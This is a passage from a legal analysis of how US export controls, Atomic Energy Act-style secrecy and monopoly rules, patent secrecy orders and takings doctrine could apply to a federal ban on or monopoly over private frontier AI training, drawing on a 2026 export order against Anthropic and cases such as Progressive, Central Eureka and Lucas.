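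Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question, and the department can still use the same theory against another lab.

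### What a judge could have reviewed

Legion would have had a difficult case even if its reading of the law was good. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that misreads a statute or lacks a reasonable explanation. But Congress exempted nearly everything the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act from the main parts of the APA. The exemption, in section 4821 as published by govinfo, covers both the duty to seek public comment on new rules and the usual right to judicial review.

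In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), the federal appeals court in Washington explained what remains. Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and the Commerce Department had put it on an export blacklist over forced labor, which the company denied using. Changji argued that the section creating the list mentions threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights. The court refused to suspend the listing.

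Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Changji could ask only for *ultra vires* review, which tests whether an agency has plainly exceeded its powers. A challenger must show that the agency violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, not just that it misread the law. Katsas quoted an earlier decision that compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in football. The court also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy, and relied on a clause that lets the department take other actions "necessary" to carry out the act.

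Legion filed in Washington, so its judge would have had to follow *Changji*. Legion's argument that a prompt releases nothing might well have won under ordinary review, but it is much weaker under *ultra vires* review because it rests largely on the department's own regulations and advisory opinions. Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own rules could support an *ultra vires* claim. The Remote Access Security Act would not have helped Legion much, because Changji had also pointed to a pending bill, and the court held that an unenacted bill could not create a clear legal command.

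The House members' question about public notice was more promising because it concerned a procedure in the statute itself. But Legion would have had to show that the procedure clearly applied to an interim letter.

The exemption does not mention constitutional claims, and the Supreme Court requires very clear language before it will conclude that Congress has closed the courts to them. Anthropic could have argued that the order violated due process because the company received no hearing, or that officials were punishing it for its dispute with the Pentagon. The digital rights group EFF objected to the order on free-speech grounds. A judge could have considered these arguments, but probably not before Fable 5 was back online. The 1952 steel seizure case moved unusually fast, and the Supreme Court still took almost eight weeks to end the seizure.

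### Why Anthropic obeyed

The government's legal theory was weak, but that made little difference on the night of June 12. Anthropic could obey or keep the models running and risk criminal penalties while it asked a court to block the order. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court and needed the Commerce Department's cooperation to get its best product back online. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded that a company may get better results sooner by negotiating than by suing.

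Other labs could draw the same conclusion. On the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. President Trump's June 2 order had left pre-release review voluntary. When a congressman asked in July what would make the next lab come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau can restrict their models if they stay out of the review. The R Street Institute calls the Fable order the preclearance system that Trump's order had disclaimed. That goes a little too far, since a lab may still release a model without asking, but it would risk receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

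The number of models that such letters could restrict depends on how the government defines a dangerous model. Hoefer contrasts two approaches. Officials could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other available models do not, which would make orders rare. Or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Nearly every frontier model has some such ability, so the second approach would let the department send a letter to every frontier lab.

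The order applied to foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If labs can reliably check nationality, Americans could keep their access under a future export order, and the government would need some other authority to cut them off.

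### Training under an export order

Lutnick's letter did not forbid training. Anthropic could keep developing Fable's successor and selling its older models, and the government acquired none of the company's weights, chips or shares. A company can train a model in American data centers with a staff of citizens and permanent residents without exporting anything. The Export Control Reform Act is therefore a poor basis for a federal monopoly, and a general ban on private training would still need a statute like the one in *Raich*.

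Export controls could still make private frontier work much harder. Labs employ many foreign researchers, and the deemed-export rule most clearly covers releases such as giving them weights or unpublished training code. If the bureau required a license for each of these researchers and granted none, a lab would have to train its next model without them. It could also lose the income from foreign customers that helps pay for training, or the income from all customers if it still could not separate foreigners from Americans.

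A court might see such a campaign as an attempt to use an export law to end domestic AI development. The major questions doctrine would give the labs a good argument, but *Changji* would make it hard for them to win on the statute alone as long as each letter dealt with foreign access. A letter that prohibited training outright would be easier to defeat, even under *ultra vires* review, because an American company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing.

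## The Atomic Energy Act, the Progressive case and secrecy for private research

Export letters can make private frontier work harder, but a federal monopoly would need a statute. Congress has created one that way before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made one federal agency the only lawful owner of the plants and materials needed for nuclear explosives. The act also made a whole field of knowledge secret, including anything private people worked out for themselves. The most serious test of that secrecy came in 1979, when a magazine tried to print an article about the hydrogen bomb.

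### The monopoly of 1946

The act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and gave it title to all existing and future "fissionable material" in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Previous owners could claim just compensation. The commission also became the sole owner of the plants that made such material, and private production became a crime carrying up to five years in prison. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they usually needed a license to transfer the ore once it was out of the ground.

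Despite the ban, private researchers could own equipment that produced fissionable material as long as the commission thought the equipment could not make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. A cap on computing power would work in much the same way, exempting small experiments and letting an agency judge how much computing power is dangerous.

Congress also carefully defined "person", a word that the summary of the Sanders–Casar superintelligence bill leaves vague. The 1946 definition included every federal agency except the commission itself, so the Army needed permission from the commission or the president to build a bomb, just as a company needed permission from the commission.

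The monopoly covered ownership of the plants more than who did the work in them. The commission could hire contractors to run its plants, and companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran some of them under federal inspection and security rules. Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI labs will work with the Pentagon as Boeing does is fairly close to this arrangement.

Congress treated patents more harshly, barring new ones on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons and revoking existing ones with compensation. Inventors had to report such work to the commission, generally within 60 days. Patents on peaceful uses remained valid, but the commission could license them to other companies in return for a reasonable royalty. In setting payments, it had to consider how much federal money had contributed to the invention. An owner who thought the commission's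 compensation offer was too low received half of it immediately and could sue for more.

The act's most unusual feature was Restricted Data, which meant "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided publication was safe. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whereas ordinary classified information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe the disclosure would injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. If the person intended to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

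### What Congress opened in 1954

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls the result a "virtual Government monopoly", which lasted eight years in its strict form. By the early 1950s, officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power, and in 1953 companies told Congress that they could make progress only if Congress eased the limits on technical data.

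The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let licensed private firms own reactors and even plants that produced nuclear material. It also opened much of the technical data to industry. The government still owned the nuclear material itself, which it distributed to license holders, until Congress repealed the ownership rule in the 1964 Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. Weapons remained a federal monopoly. Walker and Wellock recount that utilities responded cautiously because reactors were expensive and unproven, and that by August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build nuclear plants.

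People who want a federal AI project often cite competition with China. The nuclear history suggests that such competition can be used to argue for or against a federal project, because rivalry with the Soviet Union helped to justify secrecy in 1946 and private industry in 1954.

The drafter of an AI statute could also borrow findings from the 1954 act. Congress declared that processing nuclear material affects interstate commerce, and that the plants were in interstate commerce because of the risk of "possible interstate damage" from an accident. After *Morrison*, the first finding is safer to borrow.

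### An industry the government had built

The 1946 act is the closest American precedent for a federal AI monopoly, but there was very little private business for it to take over. The Army's Manhattan Project had built the plants with government money. The act required the president to transfer the project's property to the new commission, so most of the transfers were within the government. Private owners lost some patents and perhaps small amounts of material, along with the chance to enter an industry that did not yet exist.

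Almost everything in AI is already in private hands. The nuclear precedent is therefore good evidence that Congress can close a field to newcomers, but much weaker evidence of what it can do to companies already in it. A similar law for AI would have to rely far more on compensation clauses like those in the Atomic Energy Act.

AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons technology. Mark and Scher point out that nuclear physics was public knowledge, but that building a weapon took materials most people could not get. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent to those materials, but model weights can be copied easily.

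The Supreme Court also never ruled on whether the 1946 ban on private production was constitutional, and few companies had a reason to challenge it. A lab fighting an AI ban could fairly say that the country's long acceptance of the nuclear rules isn't the same as a judgment upholding them.

### An article about the hydrogen bomb

While on assignment for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, a freelance writer named Howard Morland worked out a description of how a hydrogen bomb operates. He had no security clearance. On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent his article to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and on March 7 they told the department they would publish unless a court stopped them. The government sued the next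 day.

Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on March 9. On March 26, after offering both sides mediation, he issued a preliminary injunction to block it until a full trial. He explained his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

Morland and the magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren disagreed, because the article contained concepts he could not find in the published literature. He also relied on a statement from the physicist Hans Bethe, who believed that scientists outside the weapons program did not know the design, and he noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb more than 25 years after the first American test. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need advanced industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation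 build a bomb sooner by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys."

He then reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government could help cause a nuclear war, which would make the right to publish moot. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

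This comparison is flawed because it almost ignores probability. If a judge weighs the worst imaginable outcome of publishing against the ordinary harm of censorship, the government will win whenever it can describe a catastrophe, however unlikely. Warren remarked that wise and patriotic experts held "diametrically opposite opinions" about the danger. His reasoning would be very useful to government lawyers defending secrecy for AI research, since many predictions about advanced AI involve a small or unknown chance of an enormous disaster.

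The magazine appealed. The secret appears to have been hard to protect. In sworn statements collected in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, experts wrote that the basic idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript and that many competent scientists might be able to derive it from public documents. In June, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written an article about thermonuclear weapons after a week in public libraries. The court's order barred Knoll from saying whether that article was accurate.

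In September another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter describing the bomb's design, and the government dropped the case. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban had lasted six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* published the article that November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* notes. The appeals court never ruled, leaving only a preliminary order by one trial judge, which no other court has to follow.

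### Near and the Pentagon Papers

Warren's decision fits awkwardly with the two Supreme Court cases he had to apply. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), officials had used a state nuisance law to shut down a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused them of protecting gangsters. The Court ruled 5–4 for the publisher and described protection against censorship before publication as the main purpose of press freedom. It allowed a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of soldiers.

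Warren treated the bomb's design as the modern equivalent of a troopship's sailing date, because a nuclear war could begin without warning. The comparison is strained, because an enemy who learns when a ship sails can sink it that night, while a country that had Morland's article would still have needed years of work and a large industrial base to build the bomb.

The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), concerned a classified Defense Department history of American decisions in Vietnam. The Nixon administration tried to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing it. The Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers, holding in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart, joined only by Justice Byron White, wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct,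 immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, a phrase lawyers now quote. The other four justices in the majority were at least as skeptical of the injunction.

Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because the information there was historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorized the injunction. Several justices had stressed in 1971 that Congress had not given the president the power to seek one. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, expressly let the government ask a court to stop disclosures of Restricted Data.

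A similar clause in an AI statute would answer the objection from *Youngstown* that the president was acting without Congress, but it could not lower the First Amendment standard, because Congress has to obey the First Amendment too.

### Classifying a training method

Mark and Scher regard the Atomic Energy Act as a workable model for an agency that classifies AI research, but they are less confident that courts would enforce its decisions against private researchers. Classifying a paper does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it, as the Pentagon Papers showed. If the government asked a judge to block publication, it would be seeking a classic prior restraint and would have to meet Stewart's standard. In the Progressive case in 1979, the government could point to real nuclear explosions. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused any comparable destruction,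 and concluded that courts would accept a restraint only if the government had hard evidence.

They expect licensing to do better in court if the law includes the safeguards that the encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked and makes officials justify each refusal. That seems right for a license to release a model, but the same safeguards would not make it constitutional to require scientists to get approval for their papers. The Supreme Court developed these safeguards largely in cases about obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect, so there was a category of material that censors could lawfully ban. Most AI papers do not fall into any such category. A licensing office with fair procedures would still need a constitutional reason to suppress each paper it refused.

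Suppose a university group discovers how to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power and wants to post the method online. The government could easily show that the harm would be irreparable, since nobody can recall a paper once it has spread. It would be harder to show that the harm would be direct, because a hostile reader would have to obtain chips and data, train a model successfully, and then misuse it or lose control of it. The harm would probably not be immediate either, because a large training run takes weeks or months. Under Stewart's standard, the group should win.

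Under Warren's approach it might lose. The paper could save a rival country years of failed experiments, which is close to what he feared from Morland's article. But even a judge who admired his opinion could hesitate, because a hydrogen bomb design has essentially one use, while a cheaper training method would also help people build medical and scientific models. Warren found that the definition of Restricted Data was neither vague nor overbroad when applied to Morland. But a law that made "all data concerning the training of frontier models" secret would be much easier to challenge, because it would cover university lectures and a huge number of published papers.

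The government would have a stronger case against a paper with step-by-step instructions, usable the same day, for removing the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, so that it gives reliable help in making a dangerous virus. A narrow order might survive if officials could prove that the instructions worked and that the help was not available elsewhere. They would need better evidence than they made public about Fable 5. The *Near* exception could therefore cover some specific and immediately usable instructions, but probably not training research in general.

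Officials could also prosecute a researcher after publication, which would avoid the rule against prior restraints. Mark and Scher note that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare, partly because a trial can reveal more secrets. When the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for passing documents to Israel, some containing Restricted Data, it charged him with espionage instead. Still, the risk of ten years in prison may deter researchers from publishing.

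### Doing research and publishing it

Secrecy rules restrict what scientists may tell other people, but a monopoly would also restrict what they may do, and the Constitution protects their actions less than their speech.

The 1946 act treated doing research differently from sharing the results. It directed the Atomic Energy Commission to support private research and to distribute enough material for independent work. It also stated that the ban on making atomic weapons did not prohibit research about them. A physicist could lawfully study bomb design at home but could commit a crime by sharing the results.

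The Supreme Court has never recognized a constitutional right to conduct experiments. Supporters of such a right argue that experiments are how scientists form the ideas they later publish, so a government that could ban the experiment would have no need to censor the paper. They can cite *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), in which the Court included the freedom "to acquire useful knowledge" in the liberty the Constitution protects. But that case was about teaching German to schoolchildren, not laboratory research.

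The precedents on the other side are closer. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Court upheld the government's refusal to let an American visit Cuba to learn about conditions there, and held that the right to speak does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. Federal rules also limit experiments on human subjects and work with dangerous pathogens, and courts generally treat such rules as ordinary safety regulation. In 1986, a federal appeals court struck down Louisiana's ban on experiments with fetuses because the word "experiment" was too vague, but it did not declare a right to research.

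The argument for a right to train frontier models is therefore weak. It would be stronger if Congress appeared to be using the ban to suppress ideas, for instance by forbidding only experiments that might embarrass the federal project. The argument for a right to do theoretical work would also be stronger, since a law against analyzing training methods on paper would come close to regulating thought. A ban that applied only above a high computing threshold would avoid most of these problems. It would mainly burden researchers who study behavior that appears only in very large models, because they would need the government's permission to do so.

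### Staff who sign secrecy agreements

The government has far more control over people who agree to keep its secrets. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, even after he left. He later published a book about CIA activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for approval. The government sued him, though it accepted for the purposes of the lawsuit that the book contained no classified information.

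The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against him in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). In a 6–3 decision, made without hearing oral argument, it held that he had broken a position of trust. It ordered him to hand over all his profits from the book, which had already brought him about $60,000 in advances, and to submit future manuscripts for review. Snepp argued that the agreement was an unlawful prior restraint. The majority responded mainly in a footnote, saying that he had signed voluntarily and that the agreement was a reasonable way to protect a vital interest. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the agreement existed to protect secrets, and Snepp had not revealed any.

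If a federal AI project used similar agreements, its researchers could need clearance for papers, talks and memoirs for the rest of their lives, even those containing nothing secret. They would keep some protection, since Snepp's agreement let the CIA review his writing but required the agency to go to court to block a disputed passage. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested that the CIA could have imposed reasonable limits on its employees without any written agreement.

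Snepp never claimed that anyone had forced him to sign, but under a monopoly an AI researcher could argue that signing was the only legal way to keep working at the frontier. Courts rarely treat the loss of a preferred job as duress, so the agreement would probably hold. It would not bind a researcher who refused to join. That researcher might still have to keep a former employer's trade secrets, but could publish new ideas unless the government met the much stricter standard from the Pentagon Papers case.

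### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant not to reveal an invention if it believes disclosure would be "detrimental to national security" (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). These orders can bind private inventors who have signed no secrecy agreement, and the Patent Office withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts.

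Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support, but some apply to private people or companies that took no federal money. The Patent Office imposed 39 of these private orders in fiscal 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). Some orders only forbid exports, while the strictest prohibit all disclosure. The number of new orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024, when the total in force reached 6,471, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

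The Supreme Court has never decided whether these secrecy orders violate the First Amendment. The government can argue that patent applicants are seeking a valuable privilege and can be expected to accept its conditions. A lab can avoid the system by not applying for a patent, and labs that rely on trade secrets or publish their methods have little need for one. The act would therefore cover few training methods unless Congress extended it to research that nobody had tried to patent, and the government could not defend that extension as a condition of a privilege. Congress did let inventors claim compensation for damage that a secrecy order causes, which it has not always done when it stopped people from using their property.

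## The wartime gold mine closures and bans without compensation

In October 1942 the federal government ordered the country's larger gold mines to shut down. The owners lost nearly three years of mining, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed them no compensation. A ban on private frontier training would work in roughly the same way, because the labs would keep their property but could no longer put it to its most valuable use.

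### Order L-208

The government closed the gold mines because it needed copper. Early in 1941, defense planners expected a shortage and gave copper mines priority for new machinery. Gold mines had the lowest priority, and by March 1942 the companies that later sued were relying on the equipment they already had. Then the copper mines ran short of skilled workers, many of whom had been drafted or had left for better wages. The gold mines employed the only large group of experienced miners still available.

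On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208, which gave gold mines seven days to stop new development work and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The smallest mines could keep operating at a low rate. The board did not take possession of any mine or force owners to sell anything, though from November owners needed its permission to sell certain machinery. The board revoked the order on June 30, 1945.

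Six companies eventually won in the Court of Claims, which heard suits for money against the United States. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million and took the case to the Supreme Court. Justice Harold Burton's majority opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) rejected the companies' claims. Burton reasoned that the government had not occupied or used the mines, that it had reasonably decided gold mining wasted labor and machinery needed for the war, and that the owners' losses were incidental to a lawful regulation. He added that temporary economic restrictions were minor compared with the lives and freedom that people lose in war without compensation.

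The companies also argued that the board's real aim was to get their workers, whom it had no authority to move. Burton answered that the order did not draft anyone and only made miners available "if they chose to move". He admitted that disappointingly few had gone to the copper mines. Under a ban on private training, researchers likewise would not have to join the federal project, but they could not do frontier work anywhere else in the country.

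Justice John Marshall Harlan pointed out in dissent that L-208 was the only order of the Second World War that expressly required a lawful, productive industry to shut down at a severe economic cost. The mines had no other profitable use, and by idling them and putting the miners out of work, the government "acquired all that it wanted." Harlan thought compensation should not depend on whether officials had taken "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag" on the property.

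### The coal mine with the flag

Harlan's remark about the flag referred to *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). On May 1, 1943, the government took over most of the country's coal mines to avert a national strike. Pewee's managers had to run their mine as federal agents, fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property!" The company got the mine back on October 12.

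All nine justices agreed that this was a taking, but they disagreed about how much the government owed. The mine had lost $36,128.96 under federal control, and the Court of Claims had awarded Pewee only $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase the government had ordered. The Supreme Court upheld that award 5–4. Justice Black, writing for four justices, reasoned that a government that runs a business should keep the profits and bear the losses (opinion on FindLaw). Justice Stanley Reed cast the fifth vote but would have made the government pay only for losses it had caused. An unprofitable lab under temporary federal management therefore could not be sure that the government would cover all its losses.

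So the government owed compensation for five months in which a coal mine kept producing, but none for nearly three years in which the gold mines produced almost nothing. A government that wants a cheap AI monopoly has an obvious reason to ban private training first and then buy only the assets it needs.

### Beer, whiskey and bricks

The government could also rely on a peacetime case. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when making beer was legal there. Three years later the state's voters banned alcohol. His brewery had been worth $10,000 but was worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a state does not take property when it forbids a use that the legislature considers harmful to health, morals or safety. The owner still has the property and can use it for something else.

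Congress has no general power to protect health and morals, but the Court gave it similar freedom in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919). Ten days after the First World War armistice, Congress had passed a law that banned the sale of spirits for drinking from the middle of 1919. The distillers wanted compensation for whiskey they already owned. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that Congress can restrict property as a state can when it uses one of its listed powers. He also noted that the distillers had more than seven months to sell their stock. A few weeks later the Court upheld a ban on weak beer that had taken effect immediately, so a grace period helps the government but is not essential. Congress could ban private training of frontier AI models under the Commerce Clause and cite *Mugler* to justify not paying compensation.

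The losses in such cases could be large. In 1915 the Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard in a residential area, although the owner said this would cut the land's value from about $800,000 to $60,000.

### Two lots on the beach

The U.S. Supreme Court limited this line of cases in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots where he planned to build houses. Two years later South Carolina banned construction there to protect the coast, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless. The state's highest court relied on *Mugler* and held that a law preventing serious public harm never requires compensation.

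The justices reversed that decision. Justice Scalia wrote that a regulation leaving land with no economically beneficial use is a taking, whatever its purpose. Lawyers call this the total-wipeout rule. He thought the difference between preventing a harm and providing a benefit was often "in the eye of the beholder", since a legislature could describe nearly any restriction as preventing harm. He added that none of the older cases had involved a claim that the owner's land had lost all its value.

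Scalia allowed an exception for uses that existing property or nuisance law already prohibited. His example was a nuclear plant that turns out to stand on an earthquake fault. The government could argue that training an uncontrollable model was always a nuisance. But Scalia also wrote that a use is probably not a nuisance if others in the same position may continue it, and under a monopoly the federal project would continue to train frontier models.

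The total-wipeout rule may not help a lab much anyway. Scalia wrote that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should know that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if the property's only profitable use is sale or manufacture for sale. In 2020 a federal appeals court relied on that passage to reject claims for compensation over Maryland's ban on bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster. It is less clear whether the rule covers trade secrets. As Musser explains, the two judges who struck down the Massachusetts tobacco law in *Philip Morris* disagreed. One applied the rule to trade secrets, and the other thought it covered only land.

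### The tower over Grand Central

Most takings challenges to regulation fall under the three-factor test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City* (1978). The company that owned Grand Central Terminal wanted to build a 55-story office tower on top of it. The city's landmarks commission refused, calling the design "nothing more than an aesthetic joke". The Court held that the refusal was not a taking. The company could go on using the terminal as it had for decades and could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

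Justice William Brennan admitted that the Court had no "set formula" for deciding when a regulation becomes a taking. Judges weigh the owner's loss, investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. Under the last factor, a physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than a program that spreads benefits and burdens across society. Brennan listed *Mugler* and *Central Eureka* among the decisions that had found no taking, which makes them part of the modern law.

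The Court also considers the property as a whole, so the company could not treat the air above its terminal as a separate asset and claim to have lost all of it. A lab would face the same problem if it treated the right to train its next frontier model as a separate piece of property.

### What a lab would have left

The answer depends heavily on what Congress bans. If a statute forbids only new frontier training, a lab can still sell or rent out its chips, or use them to serve existing models, train smaller ones or run other companies' software. The figures below are invented and describe a lab worth $500 billion before the ban.

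| Part of the lab's value | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Existing models, smaller models and customers | $200 billion | $70 billion |
| Expected profits from future frontier models | $200 billion | $0 |
| Total | $500 billion | $150 billion |

The lab has lost 70 percent of its value. That is a very large loss but not a total one, and Mugler received no compensation for a 75 percent loss.

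The government would also object to the third row. In a 1999 case about a college savings company, the Supreme Court wrote that the activity of doing business or making a profit is not property in the ordinary sense. If a court excluded the expected profits for that reason, the lab's property would have lost only 50 percent of its value, falling from $300 billion to $150 billion. Investors would find this hard to accept, since those profits are largely what they paid for.

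The second row could also be too pessimistic. A ban would stop every American competitor from releasing a better model, so the lab's existing models might hold their value for years if the federal project did not serve the public. If it did, customers would leave much faster. If the ban also covered running existing frontier models, it would eliminate most of the value in that row and leave the lab with little more than its hardware.

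A young lab with no product would have a stronger claim. If investors valued it at $20 billion and its chips would sell for $2 billion, it would have lost 90 percent of its value. But investors based most of the $20 billion on future models, so the lab would face the same argument about expected profits.

Labs would also have to sue at the right time. If the statute offered licenses, even ones the agency never intended to grant, a court would probably expect a lab to apply for one before suing. In *Lucas*, South Carolina argued that the suit was premature because the state had started offering special permits while the case was in progress. The argument failed mainly because the state's high court had already decided the case on other grounds.

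### What investors could expect

The AI industry has been unusually open about its own dangers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee to create a licensing agency for powerful models. That month he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Government lawyers would argue that anyone who invested after that knew strict regulation was possible.

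That argument works well against a claim over safety testing, licensing or even a pause, but less well against a claim over a monopoly, because an investor who expects licensing also expects some companies to get licenses. Officials also encouraged private development by signing contracts with the labs, and the president's June 2026 order expressly rejected licensing for frontier models. These actions make a complete ban harder to call foreseeable, although none of them was a promise that Congress would leave the industry alone.

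Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result in *Lucas* but not with Scalia's reasoning, wrote that under tests of this kind, "property tends to become what courts say it is" if owners can expect only what courts allow. Taken literally, the test would let senators weaken investors' claims just by talking about nationalization. Kennedy answered that expectations must rest on objective rules and customs that everyone involved can understand. On that view, the bills that mention nationalization as something to study should count for little, because none has become law.

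### A permanent ban in peacetime

The gold order was a temporary measure in a world war, and Burton relied on both facts. Courts have long been reluctant to make the government pay for the economic effects of war. In *Henderson v. Bryan* (1942), a challenge to tire rationing, a federal judge quoted an older Supreme Court passage saying that an embargo, a draft or a war could make valuable property "almost valueless" without anyone expecting compensation. The Supreme Court has also held that the government did not have to pay for property the Army destroyed to keep it from an advancing enemy.

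This reasoning would not cover a permanent ban in peacetime, because competition with China is not a war. The length of a ban also matters. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to apply the total-wipeout rule to a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe, partly because land regains its value once a temporary ban ends. L-208 lasted almost exactly as long. A closed mine still has its gold when the ban ends, but a frontier lab that stopped training for 32 months would return with old chips and an outdated model.

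Still, it doesn't help the labs much that *Central Eureka* was a wartime case. The Kansas liquor ban was permanent, and neither it nor the closure of the Los Angeles brickyard had anything to do with war. If Congress banned frontier training as too dangerous for anyone, including its own agencies, the decisions upholding them would support the ban better than the gold case does. A monopoly is harder to justify under those decisions because Congress would be allowing the government to do what Congress had called dangerous.

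### How the TikTok ban fared

TikTok brought the best-known recent takings challenge to a ban on a technology company. It argued that the 2024 sale-or-ban law would destroy its American business without compensation. In December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim under the total-wipeout rule. The court reasoned that ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling, and that China, not Congress, was responsible if Chinese export rules made a sale difficult. Even without its recommendation algorithm, the court found, TikTok had computer code, a brand and a huge user base that somebody would pay for. The Supreme Court agreed to hear only the First Amendment question, so it never ruled on the takings claim.

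In January 2026 ByteDance put TikTok's American business into a joint venture controlled by other investors and kept a stake of just under 20 percent. An American lab facing a monopoly could not stay in business by finding a new owner. But the court's point about assets that still have buyers would apply to any lab with chips and customers, and would probably defeat a claim that the government had destroyed all of the lab's value.

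### Clearing the field for a government competitor

A lab's best argument for compensation is that the government would benefit by taking over the activity it banned. Kansas did not start selling beer after it closed breweries, and the gold order sent miners to copper companies that belonged to other people. A monopoly statute would stop private labs from training models so that the government could train them instead, probably with the labs' former researchers and on chips the labs no longer needed. The government would get most of what a seizure would have given it, without paying compensation.

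Legal theory supports this distinction. In a 1964 article that the majority opinions in both *Penn Central* and *Lucas* cite, the law professor Joseph Sax argued that government should compensate owners when it acquires resources for an enterprise of its own, but not when it settles a conflict between private parties, such as a brickyard and its neighbors. Brennan reasoned similarly in *Penn Central*, noting that New York was not running a business that gained from the restriction on the terminal. Scalia shared this concern in *Lucas*, warning of private property being "pressed into some form of public service" under the pretense of preventing harm. His warning gained some support when South Carolina settled with Lucas for nearly $1.6 million and sold the lots for houses.

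The government has also had to pay in wartime cases where it never occupied the owner's premises. In the First World War, officials ordered a Niagara Falls power company to use all its water to make electricity for war production, which shut down a paper mill that had a right to some of that water. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the Court held that the government had taken the mill's water. The Court of Claims, in *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States*, described another case in which an order freezing stocks of silk in their owners' hands until the government was ready to requisition them was itself a taking. If Congress banned private training in January and the federal project began buying up the idle data centers in March, a lab would argue that the ban was the first step of the purchase.

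The government would argue that a ban transfers no specific property. The paper mill lost water that it had a legal right to use, and the silk owners lost control of specific goods. A lab would keep its weights and could refuse to sell its chips, and it has no property right in its researchers, who are free to leave. Congress has also removed private competitors to public enterprises before. It taxed state bank notes out of existence and closed the private mail carriers of the 1840s without paying for their lost business.

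South Carolina's liquor monopoly is an even closer example. In 1893 the state shut private liquor sellers and replaced them with state dispensaries. It paid the saloonkeepers no compensation, and its highest court first struck the law down, then upheld it. But courts at the time treated selling liquor as a privilege that a state could withdraw whenever it chose, and the Supreme Court did not recognize regulatory takings until 1922.

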